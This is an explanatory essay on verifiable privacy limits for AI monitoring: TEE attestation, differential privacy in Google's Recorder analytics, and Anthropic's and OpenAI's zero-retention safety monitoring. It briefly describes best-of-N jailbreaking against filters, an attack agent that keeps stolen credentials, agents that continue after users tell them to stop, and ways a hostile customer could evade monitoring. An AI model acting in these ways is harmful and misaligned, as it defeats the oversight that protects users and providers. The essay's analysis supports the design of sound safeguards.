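# Technically verifiable limits on what an AI oversight system can see

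## What a proof of limited access would have to show

AI companies, outside evaluators and governments monitor how people build and use AI systems. They search conversations for misuse, test models before release and, in some proposals, would inspect the data centres where companies train new models. Nearly all of this means reading private material, and the only protection for the people it belongs to is usually a promise, in a contract or a privacy policy, that the monitor reads no more than it should. Engineers have begun to build systems that let outsiders check part of that promise. These systems run the monitor on processors that shield a program from the machine's own administrators and sign statements about which program they are running.

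A bank might let its staff use an AI company's chat assistant. The company wants to search the chats for requests for help breaking into computer networks, and the bank agrees to that search only. The chats also cover mergers, clients' debts and staff sick leave, which the bank wants to keep from everyone at the AI company. The search program is the *monitor* and the bank is the *monitored party*. The *operator* runs the machines, and could be the AI company or a cloud firm that rents them out. The *verifier* checks the evidence that access is limited, which the bank would do for itself here. The *scope* of the search covers the data the monitor may read (yesterday's chats), the question it may be used to answer (is the user seeking help with a break-in?) and the answer it may release (yes or no for each chat).

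Under an ordinary contract, the bank cannot check any of this. The operator's administrators can read the memory of any program on their machines. A list of flagged chats also looks the same whether the program only read each chat once for the agreed purpose or also saved a copy of every chat to a disk.

### From published source to released key

The AI company begins by publishing the source code of the search program. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a reference design, treats the program as open to inspection and keeps only the user's data and the model's weights secret. The program is a loader that fetches the encrypted weights and data, decrypts them, runs the model and sends out the result. The bank's engineers, or auditors it hires, can read the source to confirm that nothing leaves the program except a yes or a no for each chat.

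Processors run compiled programs, however, and if the AI company does the compiling, the bank cannot tell whether the compiled program matches the source code it read. A *reproducible build* lets the bank check. The company fixes every compiler version, library and setting, so that anyone who compiles the source gets the identical program, bit for bit, and can compare its hash (a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the input changes) with the hash of the company's program. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that a build usually has several steps to reproduce: compiling the program, packing it into a container image and packing that image into the final form the hardware loads. If the output of any step varies from machine to machine, the hashes will not match.

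*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026), an essay from a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that full reproducibility is still unusual. A common substitute is a signed statement from an outside build service such as GitHub Actions, but the bank must then trust that service too. A perfect match also doesn't rule out a tampered compiler, because everyone who uses the same compiler will get the same tampered program.

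Next the operator loads the program into an *enclave*, more often called a trusted execution environment or TEE. On an ordinary cloud server, software called the hypervisor divides one physical machine into several virtual ones and can read the memory of each. An enclave uses two protections to prevent the hypervisor from reading its memory. The processor blocks other software from accessing that memory (memory isolation). It also encrypts all enclave data before sending it to the separate memory chips, using a key in hardware registers that no software can read (memory encryption). The hypervisor still supplies the enclave with disk and network, and it can switch the enclave off. It can also see which parts of memory the program touches and when, and these patterns sometimes reveal secrets.

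Intel's early enclave technology, SGX, protects a single process and required developers to write software specially for it. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP protect a *confidential virtual machine*, a whole virtual computer with its own operating system, so existing software runs with few changes. But the operating system's kernel and drivers are then inside the protected boundary too, and a flaw in any of them can expose the chats. Careful designs therefore leave out remote login, command shells and anything else the task does not need.

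While the program loads, the hardware takes a *measurement*, a hash of what it is loading. A confidential virtual machine starts in stages (firmware, bootloader, kernel, application), and the hardware can fold each stage into a register that software may extend but never overwrite:

new value = H(old value ‖ H(next stage))

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings. Two machines get the same final value only if they loaded the same stages in the same order.

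The bank now has a hash from its own build and needs to know whether a machine in someone else's building is running a program with that hash. The operator's word is worth little. Bursell (2025), in *Security for AI with Confidential Computing*, a talk by the director of an industry consortium, makes the point with a colleague who agrees to run a program in an enclave and reports that it is done. Anyone who could rely on that report would not have needed the enclave. *Remote attestation* gets the answer from the chip:

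1. The bank's software sends the enclave a random number that it has never used before.
2. The enclave generates a new pair of keys and passes the public one, with the random number, to the hardware.
3. The hardware puts both into a report together with the measurement and its own firmware versions, and signs the report with its *attestation key*.
4. The bank's software checks the signature and follows a chain of certificates from the attestation key up to the chip maker's published root certificate. The chip maker is the *root of trust*, the party the bank has to trust without further proof.
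5. The software confirms that the random number is the one it sent, that the firmware versions have no known holes and that the measurement equals the hash from the bank's own build.

Without the random number the operator could run the honest program once, record the report and replay it for ever after.

The chats stay encrypted in storage, and a separate key service holds the key. Once the checks succeed, the service encrypts that key with the public key from the signed report and sends it to the enclave, which alone holds the matching private key. An altered search program would have a different measurement, so the service would not send it the key.

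Whoever controls the key service can undo all of these protections. Pattern Labs and Anthropic analyze this problem for model weights, and it also applies to the bank's chats. The easiest choice is the cloud provider's own key service, but an intruder who takes over an administrator's account there can edit the access policy and decrypt the data without going through an enclave. The bank could run its own key service instead, but it would then have to write software that validates attestations correctly, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider a hard engineering task with its own pitfalls.

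### Extending the enclave to GPUs

A program that can distinguish a burglar's question from a security team's routine question is probably a language model, and language models run on GPUs. A GPU is a separate device with its own memory, which the main processor's protection does not cover.

Some GPUs, including Nvidia's H100, also have enclave features. In the arrangement that suits the bank, the main processor's enclave re-encrypts the chats before sending them over the bus to the GPU, which decrypts them in its private memory. During the computation, the GPU also disables the debugging tools and performance counters that could reveal its contents. The GPU has its own attestation key and certificate chain, so the bank has to verify both the processor and the GPU. Gloria Z describes how Tinfoil, a company that sells private AI services, combines these checks by having the program that boots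 the confidential virtual machine fetch the GPU's attestation and add the outcome to the machine's signed report.

The alternative is to attach an ordinary GPU to the main processor's enclave and block all other software from addressing it. The data then cross the bus unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic concede that the method "is not airtight".

Large models need many GPUs, and the links between those GPUs also need protection. Pattern Labs and Anthropic left those links out of their design, and in February 2025 Bursell described the relevant standards as unfinished. In June 2026 Gloria Z still rated GPU support as less mature than support in main processors. The bank's search is an easier case than the assistant, because a model that only sorts chats into yes and no may well fit on one GPU.

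### The five claims

For the bank to conclude that the search stays within its scope, five claims have to be true. The chain supports them unevenly.

| Claim | Link in the chain that supports it |
|---|---|
| 1. The hardware is genuine and sound | The certificate chain to the chip maker, and the firmware versions in the report |
| 2. The stated code is running | The measurement and its signature, tied to the source by the reproducible build |
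| 3. That code keeps to the scope | An audit of the published source |
| 4. No other path to the data exists | Release of the key to the approved measurement only |
| 5. All this stays true over time | A fresh random number and a new check before each release of the key |

Attestation alone shows only that the stated code is running, assuming the hardware is sound. The AI company could write another version of the search program that forwards the full text of every chat to its sales department. An enclave can run that version too, and the processor will measure it and produce an attestation with a valid signature. The two versions have different hashes, but a verifier cannot tell what either version does without matching its hash to source code and reading the code. The word "attestation" can also mislead, because it has a broader use. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and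 Attestation*, an entry in a security guide, also applies it to assurances about a model's fairness, robustness or performance, which a hardware attestation does not provide.

An AI monitor is harder to audit from its source code than most programs, because much of what determines its scope may be outside the code. A prompt typically specifies what the model checks each chat for. If the program reads its prompt from a file after launch, the measurement doesn't depend on the file's contents, so the company could replace "network break-ins" with "planned mergers" without the bank noticing. Gloria Z's remedy is to measure everything that influences the program's behaviour, including feature flags, environment variables and launch arguments. Tinfoil does this by committing to its configuration file in the measured command line.

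The model's weights are harder to check. A hash can confirm which weights the enclave has loaded, but neither the bank nor anyone else can tell from them which chats the model will flag. The guarantee has to come from ordinary code around the model, above all from an *output limit*, a fixed cap on how much information may leave the enclave in each run. If the cap is one bit per chat, even a badly behaved model cannot leak a paragraph. But an operator who may put twenty different yes-or-no questions to the same chat gets twenty bits, enough to single out one possibility among a million, so the scope has to fix the questions and the number of runs as well as the size of the answer. And if a "yes" entitles the company's staff to open the chat, that one bit gives them access to the whole conversation.

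Releasing the key only to an approved measurement protects only the copies encrypted with that key. The company's servers had to process the bank staff's chats in order for the assistant to reply. If those servers keep a log, or a backup survives somewhere, someone could read the chats there without going through the search enclave. The operator can also start a second, unrestricted virtual machine next to the attested one, and the first machine's attestation will not reveal it. The bank can tolerate this as long as the second machine cannot obtain the key or the plain text. It matters far more where the aim is *completeness*, meaning that nothing relevant happened outside what someone declared, logged or attested, as when one state wants to know whether another is hiding computing power.

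The certificate chain shows only that the chip maker vouched for a key. The chip's design may still have flaws, and researchers have broken enclaves many times. Anyone with access to the maker's certifying keys could also produce a valid attestation for any measurement without owning a chip, and the bank cannot check how well the maker guards those keys.

Evidence can also go out of date. The measurement describes what the machine loaded at launch, so it stays the same even if an attacker takes over the kernel an hour later. When researchers find a firmware flaw, attestations from the affected versions lose their value at once, so the bank must keep updating its list of acceptable versions. Each update to the AI company's search program also needs a new audit. A public tamper-evident log of releases makes it harder for the company to secretly give one customer a special version.

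### Why cryptography does not replace the enclave

Several cryptographic methods are meant to give similar guarantees without requiring trust in a chip maker. We can compare the resources they need by assuming that the bank's staff produce 20 million tokens (words or parts of words) of chat a day.

Fully homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on data that it cannot decrypt, which is close to what the bank wants. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation...* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports taking 366.4 seconds on one H100 GPU to pass 128 tokens through a model with 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. At that rate, the bank's chats would occupy about 660 such GPUs around the clock. The scheme also assumes that the server follows the protocol.

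Multi-party computation splits the data among several computers so that no single computer can read it. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviews 62 systems that use one or both of these techniques. The largest model that any of them ran under full conventional protection had 13 billion parameters, a record set in 2024. The paper projects that a 70-billion-parameter model would take between two minutes and several hours per token, compared with tens of milliseconds without protection. Enclaves add less than 7% overhead, according to benchmarks cited in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026).

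Zero-knowledge proofs let a company prove that a particular model produced a particular output without revealing the model, and the computation they require has fallen very quickly. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on less compute-intensive ways of checking AI outputs, cited a proving time of about 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, which handles a 400-billion-parameter model that uses about 16 billion parameters per token. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, puts its proving time at 71 to 93 times what a server needs to read the same prompt. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, gives FlashProve's speed as about 111 tokens per second on one H100. Sable is a rival system with an overhead of 41 to 50 times, but its proofs are not zero-knowledge. By default, a FlashProve proof checks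 one output token, which is enough for a yes-or-no verdict. The bank's 20 million tokens would keep two or three GPUs busy, so the computation required no longer rules the method out.

Such a proof hides the model's weights from the person who checks it, but the party that computes it sees everything unencrypted. Song's threat model accordingly has the provider holding all user data. The AI company could prove that it ran the agreed model on the bank's chats and reported the true answers, and still have kept a copy of every chat, because the proof does not rule out other computations. The bank could instead run the model on its own machines and send back only the answers with proofs attached. The chats would stay with the bank, but the company would have to hand over its weights, and it would need some other way of knowing that the bank had put in all the chats.

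An enclave hides the chats from the operator even while the operator's own machine searches them, and it adds a few per cent to the computing needed. Song objects that the bank then depends on the chip vendor's root keys and firmware, and on the chip's resistance to side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from traces such as timing and memory access.

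## Google's analysis of how people use AI on their phones

Google monitors AI use with a system that keeps raw data in enclaves, much as the bank would want, and has published enough code for outsiders to check part of how the system works. The data come from Recorder, a Pixel phone app that uses AI to transcribe and summarize recordings. Its developers want to know, for example, whether people mostly dictate reminders or record business meetings. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) announced the system, in which a language model reads some of the transcripts and Google receives only statistics. The system uses transcripts only from users who have turned on the "Improve for everyone" setting.

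Google calls this analysis *provably private insights*. It builds on *confidential federated analytics*, which Van Overveldt and Ramage introduced in *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (2025) to find new words for Gboard, Google's Android keyboard. Google is both the monitor and the operator, and the phone's owner is the monitored party. The phone acts as verifier when it uploads a transcript, and anyone else can read the published code and logs.

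### From a voice note to a total

*Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use*, the slides for a June 2026 talk by Tandon, a Google engineer, gives the example of a voice note about an insurance claim. The user records a reminder to call the insurer and reads out a client's name, policy number and home address. The developers need to know only that the note is a reminder.

The bank could verify an enclave before sending it a key. A phone can't always verify the enclaves that will analyze its data, because Google may not have started them yet, and the phone may be offline when they run. The phone therefore verifies a single long-running enclave, the key service, and relies on it to verify the others later.

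Before uploading the note, the phone fetches a public key from the key service and checks the service's attestation. It also fetches an access policy, which lists the programs that may process the note, their order and their privacy settings. The phone continues only if the key service's software and the policy both appear in Rekor, a public tamper-evident log. Because the log is public, outsiders could spot a laxer policy made for one phone. The phone then encrypts the note, binds it to the policy and uploads it to ordinary storage, where Google holds the file but cannot read it.

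Later, Google's scheduling software starts the enclaves and passes them the encrypted notes. The design does not require trusting this software, because the key service releases a decryption key only to an enclave whose measurement matches the policy. Inside the enclave, a language model labels each note with a category. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, explain that the program resets the model after every upload, so one person's note cannot affect the label on another's. Several enclaves then count the labels in parallel, with a cap on how much each upload can contribute. They pass encrypted subtotals to a final enclave, which merges them and adds random noise.

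Google still needs a key to read the result. To get the key, the analysis must first record in the key service which data it has used. Without this record, Google could run the same analysis a hundred times and average out the noise. Restarting the key service to clear the record would not help Google, because the service keeps the record and the decryption keys in the same memory and would lose both.

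### What the noise guarantees

A bare total can give a person away. If Google knew the labels of all but one note in a batch, it could subtract them and work out the last. *Differential privacy* is a mathematical limit on how much one record can change what an observer sees. Zhang, Cheu and colleagues (2025), in *SNPeek*, call a service (ε, δ)-differentially private if

P[V(X) ∈ Y] ≤ e^ε · P[V(X′) ∈ Y] + δ

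for every pair of inputs X and X′ that differ in one record, and for every set of outcomes Y. V stands for everything the attacker sees. The parameter ε (epsilon) limits how far the two probabilities can diverge, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases that break this limit.

Lagzdin and Ramage report ε = 1 for the Recorder statistics. Leaving δ aside, this means one record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e, about 2.7. Suppose Google wants to count notes about medical appointments, and there are 1,000 without one user's note and 1,001 with it. For a single count, the program can meet the limit by adding noise from a Laplace distribution of scale 1, which is usually a number close to zero. The chance of publishing 1,003 or more is about 2.5% if the true count is 1,000 and 6.8% if it is 1,001, a ratio of 2.7. An observer who thought it 50% likely that the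 user's note was about an appointment could become at most 73% sure, and one who started at 1% could reach at most 2.7%. The total is still useful because the noise exceeds 5 in either direction less than 1% of the time. If one upload can add to several categories, the program has to add more noise.

The δ matters when nobody has fixed the list of categories in advance. One of the categories on Tandon's slides is an encounter with aliens. If only one user had recorded an encounter, the appearance of the category would reveal that someone had. The program therefore drops any category whose noisy count is below a threshold. Very occasionally the noise will lift a category with one member over the threshold, and δ limits the probability of that.

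How much ε = 1 protects a person also depends on what counts as one record. OpenDP, which develops differential privacy software, uses taxi trips as an example. Protection for a person hides whether they took any taxis, while protection for a single trip may still reveal roughly how many they took. Google's descriptions of its system differ. Lagzdin and Ramage call the guarantee "user-level", whereas Cheu and colleagues say it protects a single upload. The two are equivalent if each phone contributes one upload to the analysis. If a phone contributes ten, the worst-case ε for its owner is 10, and the factor rises from 2.7 to about 22,000. Cheu and colleagues leave it to each team to schedule uploads so that the protection covers, for example, one user for one week. They plan to have the enclaves group uploads by user instead, using an identifier inside the encrypted data.

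Privacy loss also adds up over repeated analyses. *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* (Knop and Liu, 2025) gives the basic rule that two analyses of the same data at ε together count as 2ε. So ε means little without the period it covers. For Gboard's word search, Van Overveldt and Ramage give ε = ln 3 per device per week, which is a factor of 3 for one week and 9 for two. The previous method, in which each phone added noise before uploading, guaranteed only ε = 10 per device per day against a server that looked at individual uploads.

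The definition has to hold even when the attacker controls every record except one, which matters because Google could fill a batch with invented users. Cheu and colleagues describe such an attack on the step that automatically caps contributions. The program sets the cap at the 83rd percentile of the number of categories per upload. An attacker could mix Alice's upload with 82 invented ones that fall in one category and 17 that fall in two. Alice's would then rank 83rd of 100, so an exact percentile would reveal whether it falls in one category or two. The program therefore adds noise to this step as well, and uses a separate random share of the uploads for it. A simpler rule, such as publishing only groups of at least 50 people, fails against the same attacker, who can invent 49 of them.

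This guarantee holds whatever prompt Google gives the model. The logged policy includes neither the prompt nor the model's weights, and Google can change the prompt often. In the bank's case, a prompt that the company could swap would have defeated the agreed scope. Google's guarantee still holds after a swap because each label depends on only one upload and the noise is large enough to hide any single upload's contribution. Even if a prompt were written to pick out one person, the noise would conceal the resulting count. But users and outsiders cannot tell from the log what Google is asking, and differential privacy does not hide facts about large groups. A prompt asking how many users discuss joining a trade union would produce a fairly accurate total.

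### The system in production

The Recorder deployment uses Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model with 4 billion parameters, running inside AMD SEV-SNP enclaves. In June 2026, Tandon reported that all of Google's production workloads of this kind still ran on CPUs alone, with up to about 100,000 inputs in a batch. Speed and memory limits make it difficult to use models above 20 billion parameters. Google plans to move to Nvidia H100 GPUs and its own AI chips, which would allow more detailed analysis of the transcripts. For now, the small model limits how accurate the labels can be, and ε does not measure the model's mistakes.

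Lagzdin and Ramage also describe using a model in the enclave to grade the summaries that Recorder produces on the phone, so that developers can learn how often the feature fails on real recordings. This works because failures are common enough to count. The same system would not help a safety team find the one user who is planning an attack, because the noise and the threshold are there to hide any single user.

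Analysts also often don't know which topics to look for. Anthropic's Clio tool tells a language model to summarize conversations without personal details, but nobody can put a firm limit on what such a model lets through. Knop and Liu's alternative groups similar conversations with a differentially private algorithm, picks keywords that many of them share and gives a language model only those keywords to summarize. They compared it with a simplified imitation of Clio by trying to detect whether a particular sensitive conversation was in the data. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection, the attack scored 0.58 against the imitation and 0.53 against their method. The gap is small, and neither score suggests an easy attack. The stronger argument for their method is that its privacy limit also covers untried attacks. The method found fewer topics under stricter privacy settings.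 It does not by itself stop an operator from reading the conversations, so Cheu and colleagues want to run this kind of clustering inside their enclaves.

### What outsiders can check

Anyone can check the hashes in the log against Google's published source code, using instructions Google provides. The evidence on each of the five claims is as follows.

| Claim | What an outsider can check | What still requires trust |
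|---|---|---|
| 1. The hardware is genuine and sound | AMD's signature on the attestation, and the firmware versions that the policy accepts | AMD's chips and keys, and that AMD does not collude with Google |
| 2. The stated code is running | Hashes in the log against a fresh build of the source | The phone's own software, which checks the attestation |
| 3. That code keeps to the scope | The noise algorithm, ε, δ and the number of times an analysis may use each upload | That auditors have found any errors in the code; the choice of prompt |
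| 4. No other path to the data exists | The full list of programs that can obtain the key | That no readable copy leaves the phone by another route, and that the enclave does not leak |
| 5. All this stays true over time | Every new policy and every new version of the key service | Deletion of the data on schedule |

The phone's software is the least comfortable component to trust because Google wrote the program that checks the key service. A user who distrusts Google has to inspect that program too. The phone keeps records of the attestations it has verified, which researchers can compare with the published code, but the same software writes those records.

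Google's documents are also not quite consistent about whether the programs can be verified against their source code. Cheu and colleagues describe the key service and the processing programs as reproducible from source. The project's public code page, Google Parfait's *Confidential Federated Compute*, gives build instructions but describes a verifiable link between each program and its source as an "eventual goal". An auditor would have to run the builds to check whether they are reproducible.

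The key service erases each key when it expires, after which nobody can decrypt the data. But the service takes the time from a clock that Google controls. Google has a reason to keep that clock accurate, because a badly wrong clock would make new keys look expired or not yet valid, and phones would stop uploading. Cheu and colleagues still concede that outsiders cannot verify the deletion times.

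Google has since extended the key service to training. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, put the entire Python program that trains a Gboard model into the access policy, so publishing the policy also publishes the program. Auditors can read how the program adds noise and what it releases. The program may load settings at run time that never appear in the log, as with Recorder's prompts, and auditors then have to check that no setting could weaken the guarantee.

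### Adding cryptography to the hardware

The V in the formula covers everything the attacker sees, and an operator may see more than the published totals. Zhang and colleagues, some of them at Google, studied an analysis that Google had deployed. They showed that someone who controls the host machine can learn more from the analysis's memory activity than the noise should allow. In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) used a similar method to infer prompts to a language model inside an Intel enclave. In its notice about *TDXRay*, AMD classes such techniques as outside what SEV-SNP is meant to prevent.

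In *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, Gascón and Raykova (May 2026) presented a design in which no server ever decrypts an individual phone's data, even inside an enclave. They do not name the protocol, but their description fits one they published earlier with colleagues in *Willow* (Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues, 2024).

A simplified version using plain addition shows the principle. Three phones want to report 1, 0 and 1, where 1 means that a safety feature raised an alert. Each picks a random secret key, say 58, 21 and 40, and adds it to its number. The server receives 59, 21 and 41, which don't reveal what any phone reported, and adds them up to get 121. If it learns that the keys sum to 119, it can subtract that from 121 to find that there were two alerts, but it can't tell which phones raised them.

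In Willow, each phone also encrypts its key for a small committee, which can consist of other phones. The server adds up the encrypted keys without reading them, and the committee helps it decrypt only their sum. Other participants check the server's work so it cannot present one phone's key as the sum. Each reporting phone sends a single message and can then go offline. Google's older protocols needed several rounds, so phones had to wait for one another. Bell-Clark and colleagues point out that if ten phones connect per second, gathering 10,000 takes more than 15 minutes, and some of the first may have disconnected by then. In their tests, a phone reporting 100,000 numbers uploaded less than 500 kilobytes.

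The noise is still necessary because a dishonest server operator can leave out real phones and add invented ones until the total contains only one number the operator does not already know. Gascón and Raykova therefore have the committee unlock the total only with noise added. They also run the server's part in an enclave so that outsiders can verify its code.

If the enclave fails in this design, the cryptography still protects each phone's report as long as most of the committee is honest. Bell-Clark and colleagues tested with committees of 100 and leave open how an operator should choose the members. That choice matters a great deal when the operator also supplies the phones' software, so an outsider would want evidence that Google cannot make up half the committee with devices it controls.

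The protocol can only add numbers, which is enough to compute counts, averages and error rates. Its first named user is SafetyCore, an Android service that helps apps detect unwanted content on the phone. SafetyCore's developers want to know how often its warnings are correct, and each phone can report that as a few numbers. The protocol cannot replace the Recorder analysis as it stands, because that analysis uses a language model on the server to read transcripts, and under the protocol the server never receives them. Each phone would have to label its own transcripts with a model small enough to run on it, and the developers would have to choose their question before the phones reported. With the enclave system, they can write a new prompt for transcripts already on the server.

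Sums are also enough to train a model if each phone computes its own update and the server combines the updates. Google used to train Gboard's models this way, with secure aggregation to hide each phone's update. Daly and colleagues have moved in the opposite direction from Gascón and Raykova. Phones now upload their encrypted training data, and enclaves train the model on it. Their English model took three weeks to train instead of two months and used a third of the privacy budget, with no measurable loss in users' typing speed. However, the enclaves decrypt individual people's data during training, so a hardware flaw could expose that data, which the older method would have prevented.

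## Safety monitoring of zero-retention customers at Anthropic and OpenAI

Google's analysts want only totals, but Anthropic and OpenAI want to find individual attackers, even among business customers whose conversations they have promised not to keep. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each announced a way to do this while keeping that promise. The customer can store the conversations, the AI company's software reads them, and the AI company's staff are supposed never to see them.

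*Zero data retention* (ZDR) is a provider's commitment not to store a customer's prompts and responses after processing them. Customers have to apply for it. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days for most uses of its API, the interface that other companies' software uses to access its models. These logs may include prompts and responses.

ZDR also has exceptions. OpenAI may keep on the GPU machine, for up to 24 hours, encrypted intermediate results from a model's processing of a prompt, so the model doesn't have to process the same text twice. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company's ZDR covers its main API and its coding tool, Claude Code, but not its web console or its hosted agents, whose transcripts remain until the customer deletes them. Both companies still ran automated filters on each ZDR request as it came in.

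### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention (ZDR) on its most capable models. Under its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, the company kept all prompts and outputs for 30 days, whichever platform the customer used. The policy first applied to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5 with extra safeguards, mainly against misuse in hacking and biology.

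Anthropic's reason was that some attacks can be detected only by looking across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one will work. If the filters stop 99% of the variations and each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends 300 has a 95% chance of getting at least one answer. A company that deletes each request after filtering it has no record linking the 300, whereas a month of stored traffic would make it easy to spot 300 near-copies from one account.

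Anthropic also pointed to state espionage and data extortion, where the work is spread over many sessions. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, cites a later case from the company's threat reports, in which an AI agent used against roughly 50 organizations delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, says in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that a system must retain some information over time to detect behaviour over time.

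Under the June text of the rule, Anthropic employees could open a conversation only if it was flagged for "potential serious harm" or the customer asked in writing. Only a small group of approved reviewers could do so, using software that prevented copying and export. Every access went into a log that the reviewers could not suppress or modify. Anthropic deleted the data after 30 days unless they were part of a safety investigation or the law required it to keep them.

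Anthropic later reworded these limits and retitled the article *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. In the new version, human review goes through a "controlled access path", and a flag for "potential harm" is now one example of what opens it. A flag from the automated systems is enough to keep a conversation beyond 30 days. The new version also omits the sentence about software that prevents copying. Anthropic's practice may not have changed, but a customer can't tell. If the limits had been in an attested program, any change to them would have changed the program's measurement.

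### What customers objected to

Most of the public record of the objections comes from Anthropic, which had a reason to present them as problems it had since solved. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that most firms understood the safety argument but that many, especially in regulated industries, found the models hard to use under the rule.

Firms objected to another company holding their data and to human review of it. A bank that lets another company hold its data may have to notify its customers, amend contracts and satisfy internal rules on storage and audits. Strict rules also govern who may read law firms' privileged material, banks' non-public information and drug companies' safety reports, and those rules do not allow a reviewer at Anthropic to do so. Firms objected less to automated scanning itself. Many already monitored their own staff for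 insider threats and wanted help doing the same for AI agents, provided that Anthropic's systems met their regulators' standards.

Customers of Amazon Bedrock, a service that offers models from several makers, also complained that to use Fable 5 they had to turn on a setting that let AWS, Amazon's cloud business, share their prompts and responses with the model's maker. AWS told them that Anthropic required human review as well as 30 days' retention, but Anthropic wrote on its help page that the retained data would stay in the customer's AWS environment. InfoQ (2026) noted that some teams had chosen Bedrock because it kept their data in place.

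AWS enforces a customer's choice of zero retention by blocking requests from that account to any model that requires retention. On 12 June, three days after the release, AWS announced that Anthropic had asked it to withdraw both models from all users, citing a US export-control directive. Sharing stayed on for teams that had enabled it across a whole account, so they had to turn it off themselves, or block it with a company-wide policy, to return to zero retention.

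The retention rule remained in place after the withdrawal. In August, Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) still described it as the condition for business use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI announced its alternative on 19 August in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that a safety system needs to look across requests. Its examples were people who repeatedly probe the safeguards, coordinate across accounts or disguise an attack as routine research, and AI agents that continue after a user has told them to stop. But it said retention by the provider conflicted with many organizations' security obligations and their commitments to the people they serve.

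Under *Private Safety Processing*, a ZDR customer's conversations stay in storage the customer controls. OpenAI's automated systems read related conversations together. When they find a risk, the customer gets a full alert and OpenAI gets only the activity's category and severity. If there were 16 categories and four levels of severity, an alert would give OpenAI at most six bits of information. The announcement does not give the actual numbers or a cap on how many alerts the system may send.

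OpenAI uses the alert to decide whether to act against the account. The alert's category and severity will often not be enough to distinguish a break-in from a security team's authorized test, so the customer can appeal and may choose to send OpenAI the relevant conversations. A bank that has just lost access to a model its staff depend on may feel pressure to share them.

OpenAI also described a version in which it stores the conversations itself, encrypted with keys that the customer controls. It now documents a similar option called Private Retention with Private Safety Processing. Under this option, OpenAI keeps the content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure and excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise. The option's definition does not specify who holds the keys. For one part of the API, OpenAI may retain flagged content and a sample of other requests,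 according to the documentation.

The documentation includes two exceptions that matter for anyone relying on the August announcement:

- OpenAI may withdraw ZDR from a particular customer for a particular model, after notifying it in writing. If it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, it can move the customer to "Safety Retention", under which it may store flagged content and let staff read it.
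- OpenAI scans images and files for child sexual abuse material. If the classifier flags an image, OpenAI keeps it for manual review under every one of these arrangements, including ZDR. US law requires the company to report apparent material of this kind.

Consumer accounts are outside the scheme. Zero data retention (ZDR) never applied to them, as The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes.

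### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic changed its data retention policy on 1 September, when it released Claude Fable 5.1. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) attributes the change to pushback from enterprises. Anthropic also announced *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* (EFS) and gave eligible customers ordinary ZDR on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until EFS was ready. EFS entered public beta on 23 November.

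Anthropic consulted more than 100 customers, along with a group whose members include the security chiefs of the largest US banks. Eight of the group's members worked with Anthropic on who should hold the data and the keys, what automated review may access, and when, if ever, a person may look at the data.

Anthropic's custody arrangement is close to OpenAI's. The bank keeps its prompts and responses in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys, access rules and audit logs. Pogorelec reports that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy once the data have reached that account. The model's servers still have to process every prompt first. Customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are options that a bank has to turn on separately.

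Anthropic's software reads a rolling window of this traffic, but the announcement does not give the window's length. The software looks for serious misuse, including attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons capabilities, and for signs of stolen credentials. When it finds a pattern, it creates a "Safety Case", a report containing no prompts or responses, which the customer can feed into its usual security tools. The customer's own team then reads the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*). Anthropic says that none of its staff need to review the transcripts. It does not use the data to train models or classifiers.

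In August, Gogia described Anthropic as wanting enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold only the alert. EFS has since moved Anthropic most of the way to OpenAI's position. Leaving the investigation to the customer works well when the customer is the victim, such as when someone has stolen an employee's credentials or an agent has exceeded its instructions. It works less well when the customer is the attacker, because a front company set up to buy access would receive the warning about itself and could report back that all was well. OpenAI's design gives the provider an independent signal in that case. Anthropic announced that flags go directly to customers but did not specify what it receives itself.

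A hostile customer might also edit or delete its stored conversations before the monitor reads them. The provider would need a way to detect these changes, such as keeping a hash of each conversation when the model answers it. Neither announcement discusses this problem.

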